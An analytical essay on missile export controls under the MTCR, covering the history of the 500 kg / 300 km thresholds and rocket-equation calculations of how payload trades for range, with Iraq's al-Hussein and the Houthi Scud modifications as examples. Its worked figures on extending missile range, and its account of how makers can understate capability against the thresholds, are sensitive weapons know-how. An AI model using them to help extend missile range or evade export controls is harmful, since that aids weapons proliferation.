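# The range-payload trade-off in missile export controls and what it shows about limiting AI by capability

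## What do missile export controls limit, and why at 500 kg and 300 km?

Missile export controls are government rules on which missiles, drones, parts and know-how may leave a country. The main international set is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which seven industrial countries founded in 1987 and which now has 35 member states. Its members are strictest about rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry a payload of at least 500 kg over a range of at least 300 km. Payload here means the mass that a system carries or delivers but does not use to stay in flight, such as a warhead, satellite or camera. Range means the greatest distance over the ground that the system's design allows.

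Most of the argument over these rules concerns ballistic and cruise missiles. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early in its flight, then coasts to the target along an arc. A cruise missile flies through the air under power the whole way, much like a small pilotless aircraft.

The controls apply to transfers abroad, not to what a member builds for itself, and they cannot stop a non-member from developing a missile with its own engineers. In *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, Ozga (1994) credited the regime with slowing the spread of the technology and raising its price, but thought it could do little more on its own.

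### The negotiation, 1983 to 1987

In the 1970s the Soviet Union was selling Scud-B ballistic missiles to several Arab states. According to *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Bowen, 1997), Washington worried more about the progress of countries building their own rockets, namely Israel, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan and India, which all had civilian nuclear programmes and, Washington believed, probably military ones too. Several incidents added to the concern. Ozga lists South Korea's missile test in 1978, Iraq's attempt to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979, India's test of a space launcher in July 1980 and a West German firm's rocket test in Libya in 1981.

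These programmes were all vulnerable because they depended on foreign parts and expertise, mostly from a few industrial countries. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned in its 1980 annual report that a buyer could acquire American missile technology component by component, ostensibly for civilian use, through ordinary commercial licences. But because there were few suppliers, they could agree among themselves to restrict these exports.

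President Reagan signed a directive to that effect in November 1982. American officials opened talks with Britain soon afterwards, and Canada, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan joined shortly after that. All seven governments first met in June 1983. They reached a consensus by March 1985 and agreed to apply the restrictions before announcing them. The announcement was delayed, according to Ozga, because France wanted American concessions over the Treaty of Rarotonga, which set up a nuclear-free zone in the South Pacific. On 16 April 1987 the seven exchanged diplomatic notes and published the rules. The White House (1987) gave a commercial reason for acting jointly, which was that no country would gain or lose business by its restraint under common guidelines and a common list.

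The Soviet Union, which dominated the trade in complete missiles, took no part. American officials said it was simpler to start with close allies and invite others later. Bowen thinks the more likely reason is that the United States expected the Soviets to be uninterested or hostile, because they gained money and influence from missile sales. Russia joined in 1995, but China, which was selling missiles abroad by the late 1980s, has never become a member.

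### Why there is no treaty and no inspector

The MTCR's members describe it as "an informal political understanding" in their published answers to common questions. It imposes no legal obligations and has no system for verifying compliance. It also has no secretariat; the French foreign ministry circulates the papers. Baroness Chalker, answering for the British government in Hansard (1993), said that the regime does not bind its participants under international law, but that they are "politically committed to comply".

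Richard Speier joined the U.S. Defense Department in 1982 to start its non-proliferation office and spent ten years helping to design, negotiate and run the MTCR. In *A Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for Missiles?*, he writes that the founders considered formal enforcement and verification but rejected both, mainly because governments do not regard all missiles as bad. Anti-tank and air-defence missiles are traded routinely, and in his view they are often stabilizing because they make it harder for an attacker to act unopposed. The line between acceptable and dangerous is fairly clear for complete missiles but less clear for components, because the same part can go into either kind.

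A treaty is poorly suited to such cases. Its rules have to be clear enough to enforce, so every subtle distinction requires a body with the authority to settle it, and probably intrusive inspection. Inspectors would see missile technology up close, which could help it spread. Speier says the founders also did not want to build another bureaucracy the size of COCOM, the Western committee that reviewed exports to the Soviet bloc. He adds that parties to a treaty insist it permits whatever it does not forbid, and that countries without missiles would demand "peaceful" rocket technology in return for signing.

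The man making this argument was defending his own work, and the problems with informality appeared within a year. In the winter of 1987–88 it emerged that West European firms were supplying Argentina's Condor II rocket programme, although several of their governments belonged to the regime. Some analysts blamed the lack of an agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Bowen replies that governments negotiating a voluntary arrangement in secret were never going to create one. That seems right as an explanation, but it doesn't solve the problem.

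Informality made the arrangement comparatively quick to negotiate and easy to enlarge. Negotiations took a little over four years, compared with about seven for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In his foreword to Speier's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995), Vann Van Diepen, who led American work on the regime from 1991 to 2006, describes it as the first multilateral arrangement against missile proliferation. He expects future arms control agreements to look more like it than like formal treaties. Other states can follow the rules without joining, as Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia do, according to the MTCR's *Membership* page. Changing the rules is harder because every decision requires consensus. Russia and Ukraine are both members, and SIPRI (2022), the Stockholm peace research institute, judged that Russia's invasion had made agreement even harder.

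### Two documents and two categories

The regime is based on two texts. The Guidelines set out how governments should judge a proposed export. The Annex lists what they should control, with definitions, and has two parts.

Category I covers the most sensitive items, first of all complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that are "capable of delivering" 500 kg or more to a target 300 km away or farther. The summary attached to the U.S. Government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1987), the fact sheet for the announcement, already used this phrase. Category I also covers their major subsystems, such as rocket stages, engines, guidance sets and re-entry vehicles (the shells that protect a warhead as it re-enters the atmosphere), and the factories that make any of these.

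Category II covers everything else in the Annex. In 1987 that meant propellants, structural materials, flight instruments, test equipment and similar goods, many with civilian uses. Since the revisions of the early 1990s, it has also included complete systems that can reach 300 km only with a payload under 500 kg.

The Guidelines set a "strong presumption to deny" Category I exports. A government may approve them only on "rare occasions" and on two conditions. It must obtain binding assurances from the buyer's government that the item will be used only for its stated purpose and that nobody will modify, copy or transfer it without consent. It must also take responsibility for ensuring that these assurances are kept, which is unusual because it makes the exporting government answerable for the buyer's conduct.

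The current MTCR Guidelines apply the presumption of denial to Category I transfers "regardless of their purpose", words that the 1987 text lacked, so a civilian purpose does not exempt a transfer. The MTCR also makes no distinction between sales to members and sales to non-members. An exporter cannot avoid the presumption by putting a sensitive part inside a harmless product, because a system that contains a Category I item is itself treated as Category I unless the buyer could not separate, remove or duplicate the item.

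Only the rule against exporting factories for Category I items has no exceptions. Speier explained in *Prepared Statement by Richard Speier Before the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee Hearing* (1997) that it makes no sense for a non-proliferation regime to create new suppliers of the most dangerous goods.

Category II exports also need a licence, but the government has far more discretion over them. In each case it weighs the buyer's missile and space programmes, the likely end use, the item's importance to a possible weapon and the assurances offered. Since 1993, a strong presumption against the sale has also applied to these exports if the government judges that the item is for delivering weapons of mass destruction.

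Under the U.S. Government text, the decision to transfer an item "remains the sole and sovereign judgment" of the exporting government. The group does not vote on sales, and according to the handbook that the MTCR (2017) issued to explain the Annex, it makes no licensing decisions. The only collective check is that if one member refuses a sale and notifies the others, they have undertaken to consult it before they consider selling the same item.

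A 1989 dispute shows how the clause works in practice. France planned to transfer its Viking rocket motor technology to Brazil for a space launcher. The U.S. State Department protested, citing a possible violation, and American officials pointed out that Brazil had a history of developing military rockets from its civilian space programme. A French embassy spokesman answered that the agreement explicitly allowed such transfers in certain circumstances and that France would insist on safeguards. Ozga records that British officials thought France was deliberately reading the text loosely, but nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

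The presumption of denial is a strong default, not a ban, and national policy can loosen it. In January 2025, President Biden directed American agencies to review certain Category I transfers more flexibly, according to *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

### Where the two numbers come from

The founders wanted to stop missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and they needed a test that a licensing officer could apply. Speier told the Senate that 500 kg is "the weight of a relatively unsophisticated nuclear warhead". The Canadian government had given the same reason in a background paper on the day of the announcement. According to Ozga, the Canadians reasoned that a country new to nuclear weapons would probably start with heavy, rather crude ones. A missile that could not carry 500 kg would be of little use to such a country for delivering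 them.

Speier explained the 300 km threshold as the strategic distance in the most compact theatres where a nuclear-armed missile might be used, and Bowen says that this referred primarily to the Middle East. The Canadian paper adds a more candid reason, that 300 km was a convenient and workable figure on which the governments could hope to agree.

Both thresholds were chosen rather than set by a natural boundary. The 500 kg threshold rests on an assumption about the weight of a country's first nuclear weapons, so it becomes less effective as the country learns to build smaller ones. It also suits only nuclear weapons. Much smaller rockets can carry chemical and biological warheads, which is one reason the members widened the rules in 1993. The 300 km threshold reflects what seven governments were willing to stop selling. In May 1989 the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, favoured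 lowering the thresholds to 200 kg and 150 km. Lower thresholds would have cost members trade, since, as Ozga observed, they regularly exported smaller missiles to countries outside the regime.

### Space rockets and drones, but not bombers

The hardest question in the negotiation was how to treat rockets that launch satellites. The United States needed about 18 months to persuade the other six governments to control them as tightly as ballistic missiles. The six had good reasons to resist, since controls on launchers would cover civilian goods as well as munitions, strain relations with developing countries and threaten legitimate joint space projects. But a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also deliver a warhead to a city, and Speier writes that the hardware, technology and factories for launchers and missiles are interchangeable. By his account, all seven governments eventually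 accepted this argument.

The same reasoning extended the controls to large research rockets and drones. A reconnaissance drone that can carry half a tonne for 300 km differs from a cruise missile mainly in its payload. The Guidelines are not meant to impede national space programmes "as long as such programs could not contribute" to the delivery of weapons of mass destruction, but that condition is hard for a large launcher to meet.

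Manned aircraft can also carry nuclear bombs, but the Guidelines explicitly exclude them. An American official explained at the 1987 press conference that missiles offered far greater "speed and surprise", and that there was "no feasible way" to impose comparable controls on the world aircraft market, which had existed for decades and turned over tens of billions of dollars a year. Bowen suspects that the second reason mattered more. If so, the founders set this boundary, like the 300 km line, based partly on danger and partly on what they could hope to control.

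A missile can fly farther with a lighter payload, so a limit based on range and payload needs a rule for missiles that can trade one for the other. Bowen gives the range of the Scud-B as 280 km, which is 20 km short of the threshold, yet Speier told the Senate that Category I includes Scud missiles. These statements are consistent because a range figure holds only for a particular payload, and the same missile flies farther with a lighter one.

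## How does a missile exchange payload for range?

A ballistic missile's range depends mainly on how fast it is moving when its engine stops, and the same fuel pushes a lighter payload to a higher speed. The Scud-B has a range of 280 km with a payload of about a tonne. Two short equations show how much farther it could go with a lighter payload.

### From mass to speed, and from speed to range

A rocket moves forward by throwing gas backward. If it expels a small mass of gas dm at exhaust speed vₑ, conservation of momentum gives the remaining rocket, of mass m, an extra speed of vₑ × dm/m. Early in the burn the rocket still holds most of its fuel, so m is large and each kilogram of gas adds little speed. Near the end m is small and each kilogram adds much more. Summing over the whole burn gives the rocket equation:

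speed gained = vₑ × ln(full mass ÷ mass at burnout)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and both masses include the payload. Engineers usually state the exhaust speed as a "specific impulse" in seconds, which is the exhaust speed divided by the acceleration of gravity, g (9.807 m/s²). Gravity and air resistance slow the missile as it climbs, and subtracting those losses from the speed in the equation gives the burnout speed, v.

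The second equation turns that speed into distance. Over flat ground with no air, an object launched at speed v and angle θ stays up for 2v sin θ ÷ g seconds while moving horizontally at v cos θ. It therefore lands at a distance of v² sin 2θ ÷ g, which is greatest at a launch angle of 45 degrees:

range = v² ÷ g

Because the speed is squared, 10 per cent more speed gives 21 per cent more range.

Take a notional missile with 4,000 kg of propellant, an empty mass of 1,200 kg without its payload, a specific impulse of 230 seconds and losses of 700 m/s. Its exhaust speed is 230 × 9.807, or about 2,256 m/s. With a 1,000 kg payload it weighs 6,200 kg at launch and 2,200 kg at burnout, a ratio of 2.82, whose logarithm is 1.036. The rocket equation then gives 2,337 m/s, the losses reduce this to 1,637 m/s, and the range is 273 km. The same steps with lighter payloads give these results:

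| Payload (kg) | Full mass (kg) | Mass at burnout (kg) | Ratio | Speed before losses (m/s) | Burnout speed (m/s) | Range (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6,200 | 2,200 | 2.82 | 2,337 | 1,637 | 273 |
| 800 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 3.00 | 2,478 | 1,778 | 322 |
| 500 | 5,700 | 1,700 | 3.35 | 2,729 | 2,029 | 420 |
| 250 | 5,450 | 1,450 | 3.76 | 2,987 | 2,287 | 533 |

Halving the payload from 1,000 to 500 kg raises the speed before losses by only 17 per cent, but the losses stay the same, so the burnout speed rises by 24 per cent. Range grows with the square of burnout speed, so it increases by 54 per cent. Each 100 kg removed adds more range as the payload shrinks, from about 25 km near the top of the table to about 45 km near the bottom, because it is a growing share of the mass left at burnout.

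For the same reason, a missile with a high empty mass gains less range from a lighter warhead. Taking 500 kg off the notional missile's payload cuts its burnout mass by 23 per cent. North Korea's larger Nodong missile has an empty mass of nearly four tonnes, so the same reduction from a one-tonne payload cuts its burnout mass by only about 10 per cent. Schiller and Schmucker (2016) note in *Flashback to the Past* that the Nodong's high empty mass makes its gains from lighter warheads unimpressive. Two missiles with the same advertised payload and range can therefore have quite different ranges with a 500 kg payload. To estimate the difference, an analyst needs at least each missile's propellant mass, empty mass and engine performance.

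### What the simple formula leaves out

The formula ignores the curvature of the Earth, the missile's height and distance travelled at burnout, and the drag on its way down. It also uses the same speed losses for every payload, although a heavier missile climbs more slowly and loses more speed to gravity. It uses one value for specific impulse, although a rocket engine is more efficient in thin air. Schiller and Schmucker's thrust figures for the Scud engine imply a specific impulse of about 230 seconds at sea level and 254 in a vacuum.

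The simple formula underestimates the Scud-B's range by about a fifth. With losses of 700 m/s, it gives 239 km, while a fuller calculation gives 290 to 300 km. For the fuller calculation, Wright and Kadyshev (1994), in *An Analysis of the North Korean Nodong Missile*, computed the flight path step by step over a round Earth with an atmosphere, using drag measurements from the German V-2. Their model of the Scud-B has 4,000 kg of propellant, an empty mass of 1,385 kg and a payload of 985 kg.

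The formula does much better on the rate of exchange. Wright and Kadyshev found that a Scud-B would have to shed more than 150 kg of payload to gain 40 km, or a little under 27 km per 100 kg. Over nearly the same span of payloads, the formula gives 25 km per 100 kg for the notional missile. So it is adequate for showing how range changes with payload, but an official deciding whether a missile reaches 290 or 310 km would need a proper simulation and good data.

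Even simulations depend on uncertain inputs. Wright and Kadyshev assumed a specific impulse of 230 seconds for the Soviet Scud. Wright's later paper for a U.S. commission on missile threats, *An Analysis of the North Korean Missile Program*, used 222 seconds.

### Two ways to quote a figure below the threshold

The notional missile can carry 500 kg to 420 km, well past the 300 km threshold. Its maker still has two accurate ways to describe it as less capable.

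The missile can be described accurately in two ways that keep either its range below 300 km or its payload below 500 kg. With a 1,000 kg payload, its range is 273 km, and any payload above about 890 kg keeps the range under 300 km. With a 450 kg payload, it flies 440 km, but the payload is below 500 kg. Both descriptions are true points on the missile's range-payload curve, but they leave out the payloads between 500 and about 890 kg, where it exceeds both thresholds.

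A specification can understate what a system can do even if the maker doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because it normally describes the warhead or satellite that the system was designed to carry. The handbook to the MTCR Annex gives the example of a space rocket specified for satellites lighter than 500 kg. Such a rocket might be able to carry more than 500 kg farther than 300 km, because sending a load that far along an arc takes much less speed than putting it into orbit.

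Range always falls as payload rises, so one point on the curve, the range with exactly 500 kg, shows whether a missile can carry at least 500 kg to at least 300 km. That range must be 300 km or more.

A missile that flies far with a light payload can still fall short of the 300 km threshold when it carries 500 kg. Li (2000), in *Ballistics Missile Defense and the Missile Technology Control Regime*, calculated this trade-off for a planned American naval interceptor, a missile meant to destroy other missiles in flight. Fired at a target on the ground with its own very light payload, it would travel about 2,500 km. With 500 kg aboard, it would burn out at 1.42 km/s and travel 261 km. Li, a Chinese critic of the project, thought that errors in the model or a simple engine upgrade could close the 39 km gap.

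Li's figures also show that the flat-Earth formula underestimates range. At 1.42 km/s it gives only 206 km, because it ignores the 54 km of height that the interceptor has already gained at burnout. At 4.5 km/s, Li's speed for the light payload, it gives 2,065 km, and most of that shortfall comes from ignoring the Earth's curvature.

### Iraq's al-Hussein

Iraq made this exchange on a large scale in the 1980s, during its war with Iran. Its Soviet Scud-Bs could not reach Tehran, while Iran's Scuds could hit Baghdad, which is much closer to the border. Iraq therefore developed the al-Hussein, a Scud-B with longer tanks and a lighter warhead.

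The US Department of Defense reports that Iraq's modification of the Scud-B into the al-Hussein cut the warhead from 2,200 pounds (about 1,000 kg) to less than 1,100 (about 500 kg). It increased the propellant from about 8,700 pounds (3,950 kg) to 11,000 (5,000 kg), and the range rose from 300 km to at least 600 km. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Missile Program Profile*, Iranian specialists who examined the wreckage found that the Iraqis had cut the tanks in half and welded in extra sections, 85 cm for the oxidizer and 45 cm for the fuel. The specialists believed that the sections came from other Scuds, and that Iraq used three Scud-Bs to make two al-Husseins. Iraq fired the first al-Husseins at Tehran in February 1988. The Defense Department reports that more than a quarter of the city's ten million people fled during the seven weeks of missile attacks that followed.

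Sources disagree about the Al Hussein's payload. The Wisconsin Project estimates about 500 kg. Theodore Postol, an American professor of science and security policy, gives 300 kg, and the Federation of American Scientists' page *Al Hussein / al-Husayn* gives 300 to 350 kg. The Washington Institute, a think tank, gives no more than about 190 kg. That last figure may count only part of the warhead, since the Wisconsin Project gives the same number for the explosive alone, which Iraq had reduced from 800 kg.

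The rocket equation can separate the effect of the lighter warhead from that of the added fuel. The calculation below uses Wright and Kadyshev's masses for the two missiles and a specific impulse of 230 seconds for both. It sets the speed losses at 530 m/s instead of 700 m/s so that the formula matches their simulated range for the Scud-B.

| Version | Propellant (kg) | Empty mass (kg) | Payload (kg) | Estimated range (km) |
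|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scud-B | 4,000 | 1,385 | 985 | 295 |
| Lighter warhead only | 4,000 | 1,385 | 500 | 424 |
| Longer tanks only | 5,000 | 1,500 | 985 | 391 |
| Both changes | 5,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 537 |

The lighter warhead alone adds 129 km and the longer tanks alone add 96 km. Together they add 242 km, more than the sum, because extra fuel adds more range to a lighter missile. The warhead accounts for 53 per cent of the gain if it is counted first and 60 per cent if the tanks are counted first.

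The true share is probably a little higher. For the same lengthened missile with a slightly better engine and a 700 kg payload, Wright and Kadyshev's simulation gives a range of 500 km, while the adjusted formula gives 521 km. A missile carrying more propellant on the same engine rises more slowly and loses more speed to gravity, so the formula somewhat overstates the benefit of the longer tanks.

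The estimate of 537 km is also short of the 600 km or more that the al-Hussein reportedly flew. The formula gives 600 km for a payload of about 350 kg, which is closer to the figures from Postol and the Federation of American Scientists than to 500 kg. But the formula is too rough to show which payload figure is right.

The two changes matter differently for export control because a buyer can put a lighter warhead on the missile as delivered but has to rebuild it to lengthen the tanks. Postol describes the al-Hussein as an "apparently minor modification" that still took Iraq several years, even with help from European contractors. Iraq probably needed both changes. Tehran is about 480 km from the border, and neither change alone would have carried a 500 kg warhead that far.

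Wright's paper for the commission describes an option between the two. North Korea's version of the longer-range Scud flies 500 km with a 700 kg payload. Wright calculates that it could do this with hardly any lengthening if it used a slightly more energetic propellant and carried fuel in the space freed by the smaller payload.

A more recent case shows that a lighter warhead can add only so much range. Houthi forces in Yemen have hit central Israel, close to 2,000 km away, with missiles whose wreckage contains Scud engines. In *Houthis have previously used modified Scud missiles to strike Israel*, Savelsberg (2025) started from an earlier Houthi version that could plausibly fly 1,400 km with a 250 kg re-entry vehicle. Reducing the re-entry vehicle to 100 kg alone raised the simulated range to 1,656 km, less than half of the increase needed to reach 2,000 km. To reach that distance, the missile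 also needed tanks at least 1.5 m longer and a very light structure, with the empty rocket making up no more than 12 per cent of its fuelled mass, payload excluded. These masses are estimates that Savelsberg inferred from photographs, video and debris.

### Engineering limits on the exchange

A missile designed for one payload does not necessarily fly well with another. The first difficulty is that a lighter warhead moves the centre of gravity backward, which makes the missile less stable. The Scud's warhead stays attached to the empty body all the way down, so the whole missile has to remain stable during re-entry. The al-Hussein often became unstable and broke up, which the Defense Department attributes to its altered balance combined with higher speed and more heating.

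Wright gives the rate of heating during re-entry as proportional to the density of the air multiplied by the cube of the speed. If the notional missile re-enters at roughly its burnout speed, halving its payload to 500 kg raises the heating rate by about 90 per cent at the same air density. A designer can reduce the heating with a blunter warhead, which slows down higher in the atmosphere but is less accurate because it drifts more in the wind.

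The airframe also has to withstand larger forces, especially if it has been lengthened. Savelsberg thinks the stretched Houthi missiles are probably flimsy and that this may explain some of their failures in flight. A detachable warhead avoids part of this problem, because it no longer matters if the body breaks up behind it. Wright and Kadyshev point out that separating the warhead does not require sophisticated technology, though careless separation can make the warhead tumble.

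More fuel also means a longer burn, and a simple engine may overheat. In 1994 Wright and Kadyshev suggested, based on the al-Hussein, that the Scud engine might not tolerate more than about 25 per cent extra fuel. Iraq had also built the al-Abbas, with 40 per cent more fuel, but never used it in the 1991 war. Their estimate now looks too low. In September 2016 North Korea fired three Scuds of a new type that reportedly flew 1,000 km each. In Schiller and Schmucker's reconstruction, the missile carries 7,730 kg of propellant and a 500 kg warhead, and a standard Scud engine burns for 128 seconds, twice as long as in the original. The design needs a light aluminium tank that probably cannot be transported full, so crews have to fuel the missile at the launch site.

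The main obstacle to replacing a light payload with a heavy one is the warhead's diameter. Li's interceptor is 34 cm across, and he estimated that a 500 kg nuclear warhead of the implosion type, which squeezes its core with explosives, would be 58 to 76 cm wide. A warhead wider than the missile's body makes the missile less stable. Diameter matters less for chemical and biological agents because they can fill a container of almost any shape.

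Li argued that none of this prevents the exchange, since instability had not kept the al-Hussein from reaching its intended range. The evidence from the war supports him on distance, but the modified missile was less accurate. By the Defense Department's figures, half of Scud-Bs should land within about 1 km of their target, compared with 1.6 to 3.2 km for the al-Hussein. That rules out most military targets but still allows attacks on cities, which is how Iraq used the missile. An export control that discounted the exchange because the modified missile would be crude would overlook this use.

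### Cruise missiles and drones

Cruise missiles and most drones burn fuel with oxygen from the air and use wings to stay up, so their range depends on how long they can keep flying. The standard estimate comes from an equation named after the French aircraft builder Louis Breguet. For a jet it is:

range = (speed ÷ fuel consumption) × (lift ÷ drag) × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

Fuel consumption here means the weight of fuel burned per hour for each unit of thrust. The ratio of lift to drag measures how efficiently the wings carry the aircraft. For propeller aircraft, propeller efficiency and the fuel burned per unit of power replace the first term. The equation assumes steady cruising and ignores take-off and climb.

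A cruise missile's range is proportional to the logarithm of a mass ratio, whereas a ballistic missile's speed is proportional to such a logarithm and its range depends on the square of that speed. Removing payload without adding fuel therefore extends a cruise missile's range less. A hypothetical cruise missile has an empty mass of 700 kg, 300 kg of fuel and a 500 kg payload. It flies at 800 km/h with a fuel consumption of 0.8 per hour and a lift-to-drag ratio of 6. Speed divided by consumption, multiplied by the lift-to-drag ratio, is 6,000 km. The missile's mass falls from 1,500 to 1,200 kg during the flight, which gives a range of 1,339 km. If the operator halves the payload and changes nothing else, the range rises by 23 per cent to 1,647 km.

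Replacing the missing 250 kg with fuel has a much larger effect. The missile again starts at 1,500 kg but ends at 950 kg, and the range doubles to 2,741 km. That gain requires room for all 250 kg of fuel. Kerosene is less than half as dense as a typical explosive warhead, so the space left by 250 kg of warhead may hold only about 100 kg of fuel, which gives a range of 2,108 km. The fuel also needs a tank connected to the engine and placed so that the aircraft stays balanced as the tank empties. A drone with fittings for external tanks can make the change easily, but a slim cruise missile with a fixed warhead section needs rebuilding.

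Operators can also leave fuel behind to lift a heavier load, and this trade matters more for large drones. The MTCR handbook describes high-altitude drones that stay up for 24 to 48 hours, and gives 360 to 640 km/h as the usual speed of drones other than cruise missiles. At the lowest of those speeds, a 24-hour flight covers more than 8,600 km. Such an aircraft could leave most of its fuel behind and still easily fly more than 300 km. Whether it crosses the threshold therefore depends mainly on whether its structure, wings and mountings can carry 500 kg, even if its maker advertises a lighter load and a much longer flight.

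## Do the rules test what a missile can do or what its maker declares?

The MTCR's rules test what a missile can do rather than what its maker declares, though the maker's specification may help an official work out what the missile can do. The test is based on the words "capable of delivering", which have been in the Annex since 1987. Members later made these words harder to evade by adding an instruction on trading range against payload, an explanation of "capable of", and definitions of range and payload.

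All four appear in the 14 March 2024 edition of the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex*. NTI, an American non-profit that follows arms control, lists only one change in that edition, to a note on iron alloys. The European Union was still using that edition in November 2025, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

### The instruction on the trade-off

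The introduction to the Annex requires governments to "take account of the ability to trade off" range and payload when they review export applications. This requirement covers complete rockets and drones, both those in Category I and those in Item 19, which carry lighter payloads. It also covers any listed equipment, material, software or technology that could go into such systems.

If the notional missile's maker applies to export it as a weapon that carries 1,000 kg to 273 km, the official also has to consider how far it flies with a lighter warhead. With 500 kg, it flies 420 km. If the application is for a rocket motor case instead, he has to assess the missile that the case might go into in the same way.

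The instruction concerns the review of applications and does not mention categories, so a government might treat the trade-off as one factor among many, put the missile outside Category I because of its declared range, and approve the sale. Item 1 of the Annex, which sets the Category I thresholds, makes that hard to justify, because a missile that can carry 500 kg to 420 km meets them whatever else it can do. On this reading, the instruction stops officials from relying on a single declared combination of range and payload, and extends the same reasoning to parts, without widening Category I.

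### "Capable of" and "specially designed"

Under the Annex, an item is "capable of" a purpose if it is suitable for it, even if nobody configured, modified or specified the item for that purpose. The Annex gives the example of a memory circuit built to military specifications, which is capable of operating in a guidance system even if its buyer wants it for something else. The explanation mentions equipment and parts but not complete missiles, though the Annex lists complete rockets and drones under the heading of equipment. NASA's *MTCR Scope*, a slide on export control, summarizes the rule as "Capability regardless of name/kind".

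Elsewhere the Annex uses narrower terms that depend on design or purpose. "Designed or modified" describes an item that was developed or modified in a way that made it fit for a particular application, even if it has other uses. For example, a titanium-coated pump designed for a missile qualifies even though a factory could use it to pump corrosive liquids. "Specially designed" is much stricter, because the item must have no other function or use.

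Because Item 1 covers rockets "capable of" carrying 500 kg to 300 km, their designers' intentions don't matter. If it covered only rockets "specially designed" to do so, it would cover almost nothing, since satellite launchers and missiles built for one-tonne warheads have other uses. "Designed or modified" would cover more but would invite argument about what the designers intended.

The Annex uses "specially designed" for the factories that make Category I systems. A capability test would cover many ordinary machine tools, because they could make some part of a missile. The narrower term avoids restricting general industry, but it lets suppliers argue that their equipment has another use.

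One older entry combines a capability test with the maker's own description. The U.S. Government text of the Annex from June 1996 covered certain flow-forming machines, which shape metal into parts such as motor cases, if they could be fitted with computer controls. This applied even if the supplier delivered the machine without them. The evidence that a machine could be fitted with the controls was "the manufacturer's technical specification". Item 1 contains no such reference to the manufacturer.

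Under the explanation of "capable of", a missile can count as capable of a range without any prior modification, but the term does not cover everything the missile could become after rebuilding. The al-Hussein illustrates the difference because it combined a lighter warhead with longer tanks. A Scud-B with a lighter warhead is still much the same missile, and the instruction on trade-offs plainly covers it. Lengthening the tanks produces a different missile, which holds more fuel than the original could. An official can still weigh the danger of such rebuilding when he considers the buyer's missile programme, but the Scud-B as delivered does not have the resulting range.

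### How to measure range

The Annex defines range as the maximum distance over the ground in stable flight. The notes set the conditions for determining range, and each condition rules out a way of quoting a lower figure.

The range must be calculated with the system "fully loaded with fuel or propellant". Without that condition, a maker could quote a shorter range based on part-filled tanks, even though the buyer could fill them later. The notional missile holds 4,000 kg of propellant. With a 500 kg payload, the simple formula from the rocket equation gives a range of 420 km with full tanks and 290 km with 3,200 kg of propellant.

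For a rocket, the official must use the trajectory that gives the greatest range, which under the simple formula is a launch angle of 45 degrees. At 70 degrees the missile climbs higher, but its range falls by 36 per cent, to 270 km. The calculation must also assume no wind and the International Civil Aviation Organization's standard atmosphere, a reference table of air pressure, temperature and density by height, so a maker cannot lower the calculated range by assuming a headwind or unusually dense air.

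For a drone or cruise missile, the official must calculate range as the farthest it can fly one way at its most fuel-efficient speed and altitude. A drone that can fly 200 km out and back has a range of at least 400 km, since an operator using it as a weapon would not need it to return.

The altitude condition responded to a dispute. Richard Speier told the Arms Control Association's *MTCR Closes Some Loopholes* (2002) that some members had calculated cruise missile ranges at unfavourable altitudes and then argued that the missiles qualified for export. At better altitudes, the same missiles would not have qualified. Speier thought the new wording "closed some very important loopholes". Flying low is a normal way to avoid radar, so a range calculated at low altitude could be accurate for the intended mission. It is shorter because the dense air near the ground increases drag. In the Breguet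 equation, if flying low cuts the ratio of lift to drag from 6 to 4, the range falls by a third, enough to bring a 420 km missile down to 280 km.

The official must also disregard operational restrictions and any limits that come from telemetry (the radio signals a vehicle sends to report its condition), data links or "other external constraints". If a drone has fuel for 2,000 km but its ground station loses contact at 200 km, its range under the rules is 2,000 km, because a buyer could use a satellite link or program the route in advance.

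A range limit in the missile's own software, such as a guidance computer programmed to reject any target beyond 290 km, is a harder case. The better reading is that the limit doesn't count, because it is an operational restriction. Removing it leaves the engine, tanks and structure unchanged, and a missile can be "capable of" the longer distance without being configured for it. But the maker can call the limit part of the design rather than an external constraint. The Annex does not mention software limits by name, and the MTCR has no body that could settle the dispute.

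The words "stable flight" in the Annex's definition of range help the exporter. If a missile tends to break up on its way down when it carries a lighter warhead, as the al-Hussein did, an exporter could argue that the extra distance does not count as range. The definition sets no standard for how stable the flight must be, or for how many test failures would show that it was unstable.

### What counts as payload

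Payload means everything a system can carry that it does not use to stay in flight, so an exporter cannot count only the explosive and treat the rest of the load as part of the vehicle. The notes to the definition list what counts as payload for each type of vehicle. For many parts, they apply a physical test of whether the part can be removed "without violating the structural integrity of the vehicle".

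| Vehicle | Counts as payload | Counts if removable without structural damage |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile with a separating warhead | Re-entry vehicles with their own guidance and countermeasures; munitions; arming and fuzing devices; decoys and jammers that separate; the final stage that releases the re-entry vehicles, except parts that other stages need | Supports and release mechanisms for the munitions |
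| Ballistic missile with an attached warhead | Munitions; arming and fuzing devices | Supports and release mechanisms; countermeasures |
| Space launcher | Satellites and other spacecraft; the adapters that join them to the rocket, including separation systems and small motors for the final manoeuvres | No such test |
| Research (sounding) rocket | Mission equipment, such as recorders and transmitters | Recovery equipment, such as parachutes |
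| Cruise missile | Munitions; arming and fuzing devices | Supports and release mechanisms; countermeasures; equipment that alters the missile's signature, such as its appearance on radar |
| Other drones | Munitions; arming and fuzing devices; mission equipment, such as sensors | Supports and release mechanisms; countermeasures; signature equipment; recovery equipment |

Suppose a cruise missile has a 430 kg warhead, a 50 kg cradle that holds it and 30 kg of decoys, and the cradle and decoys can be unbolted. Its maker may advertise a 430 kg payload, but under the Annex the payload is 510 kg. An unarmed reconnaissance drone also has a payload, because its cameras and radios count.

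The removal test makes sense because removing a part frees its mass for something else. A maker could avoid the test by building the cradle permanently into the airframe. That would actually limit the buyer, who could no longer replace that mass with explosive without rebuilding the missile. But the official and the maker may well disagree about what counts as structural damage.

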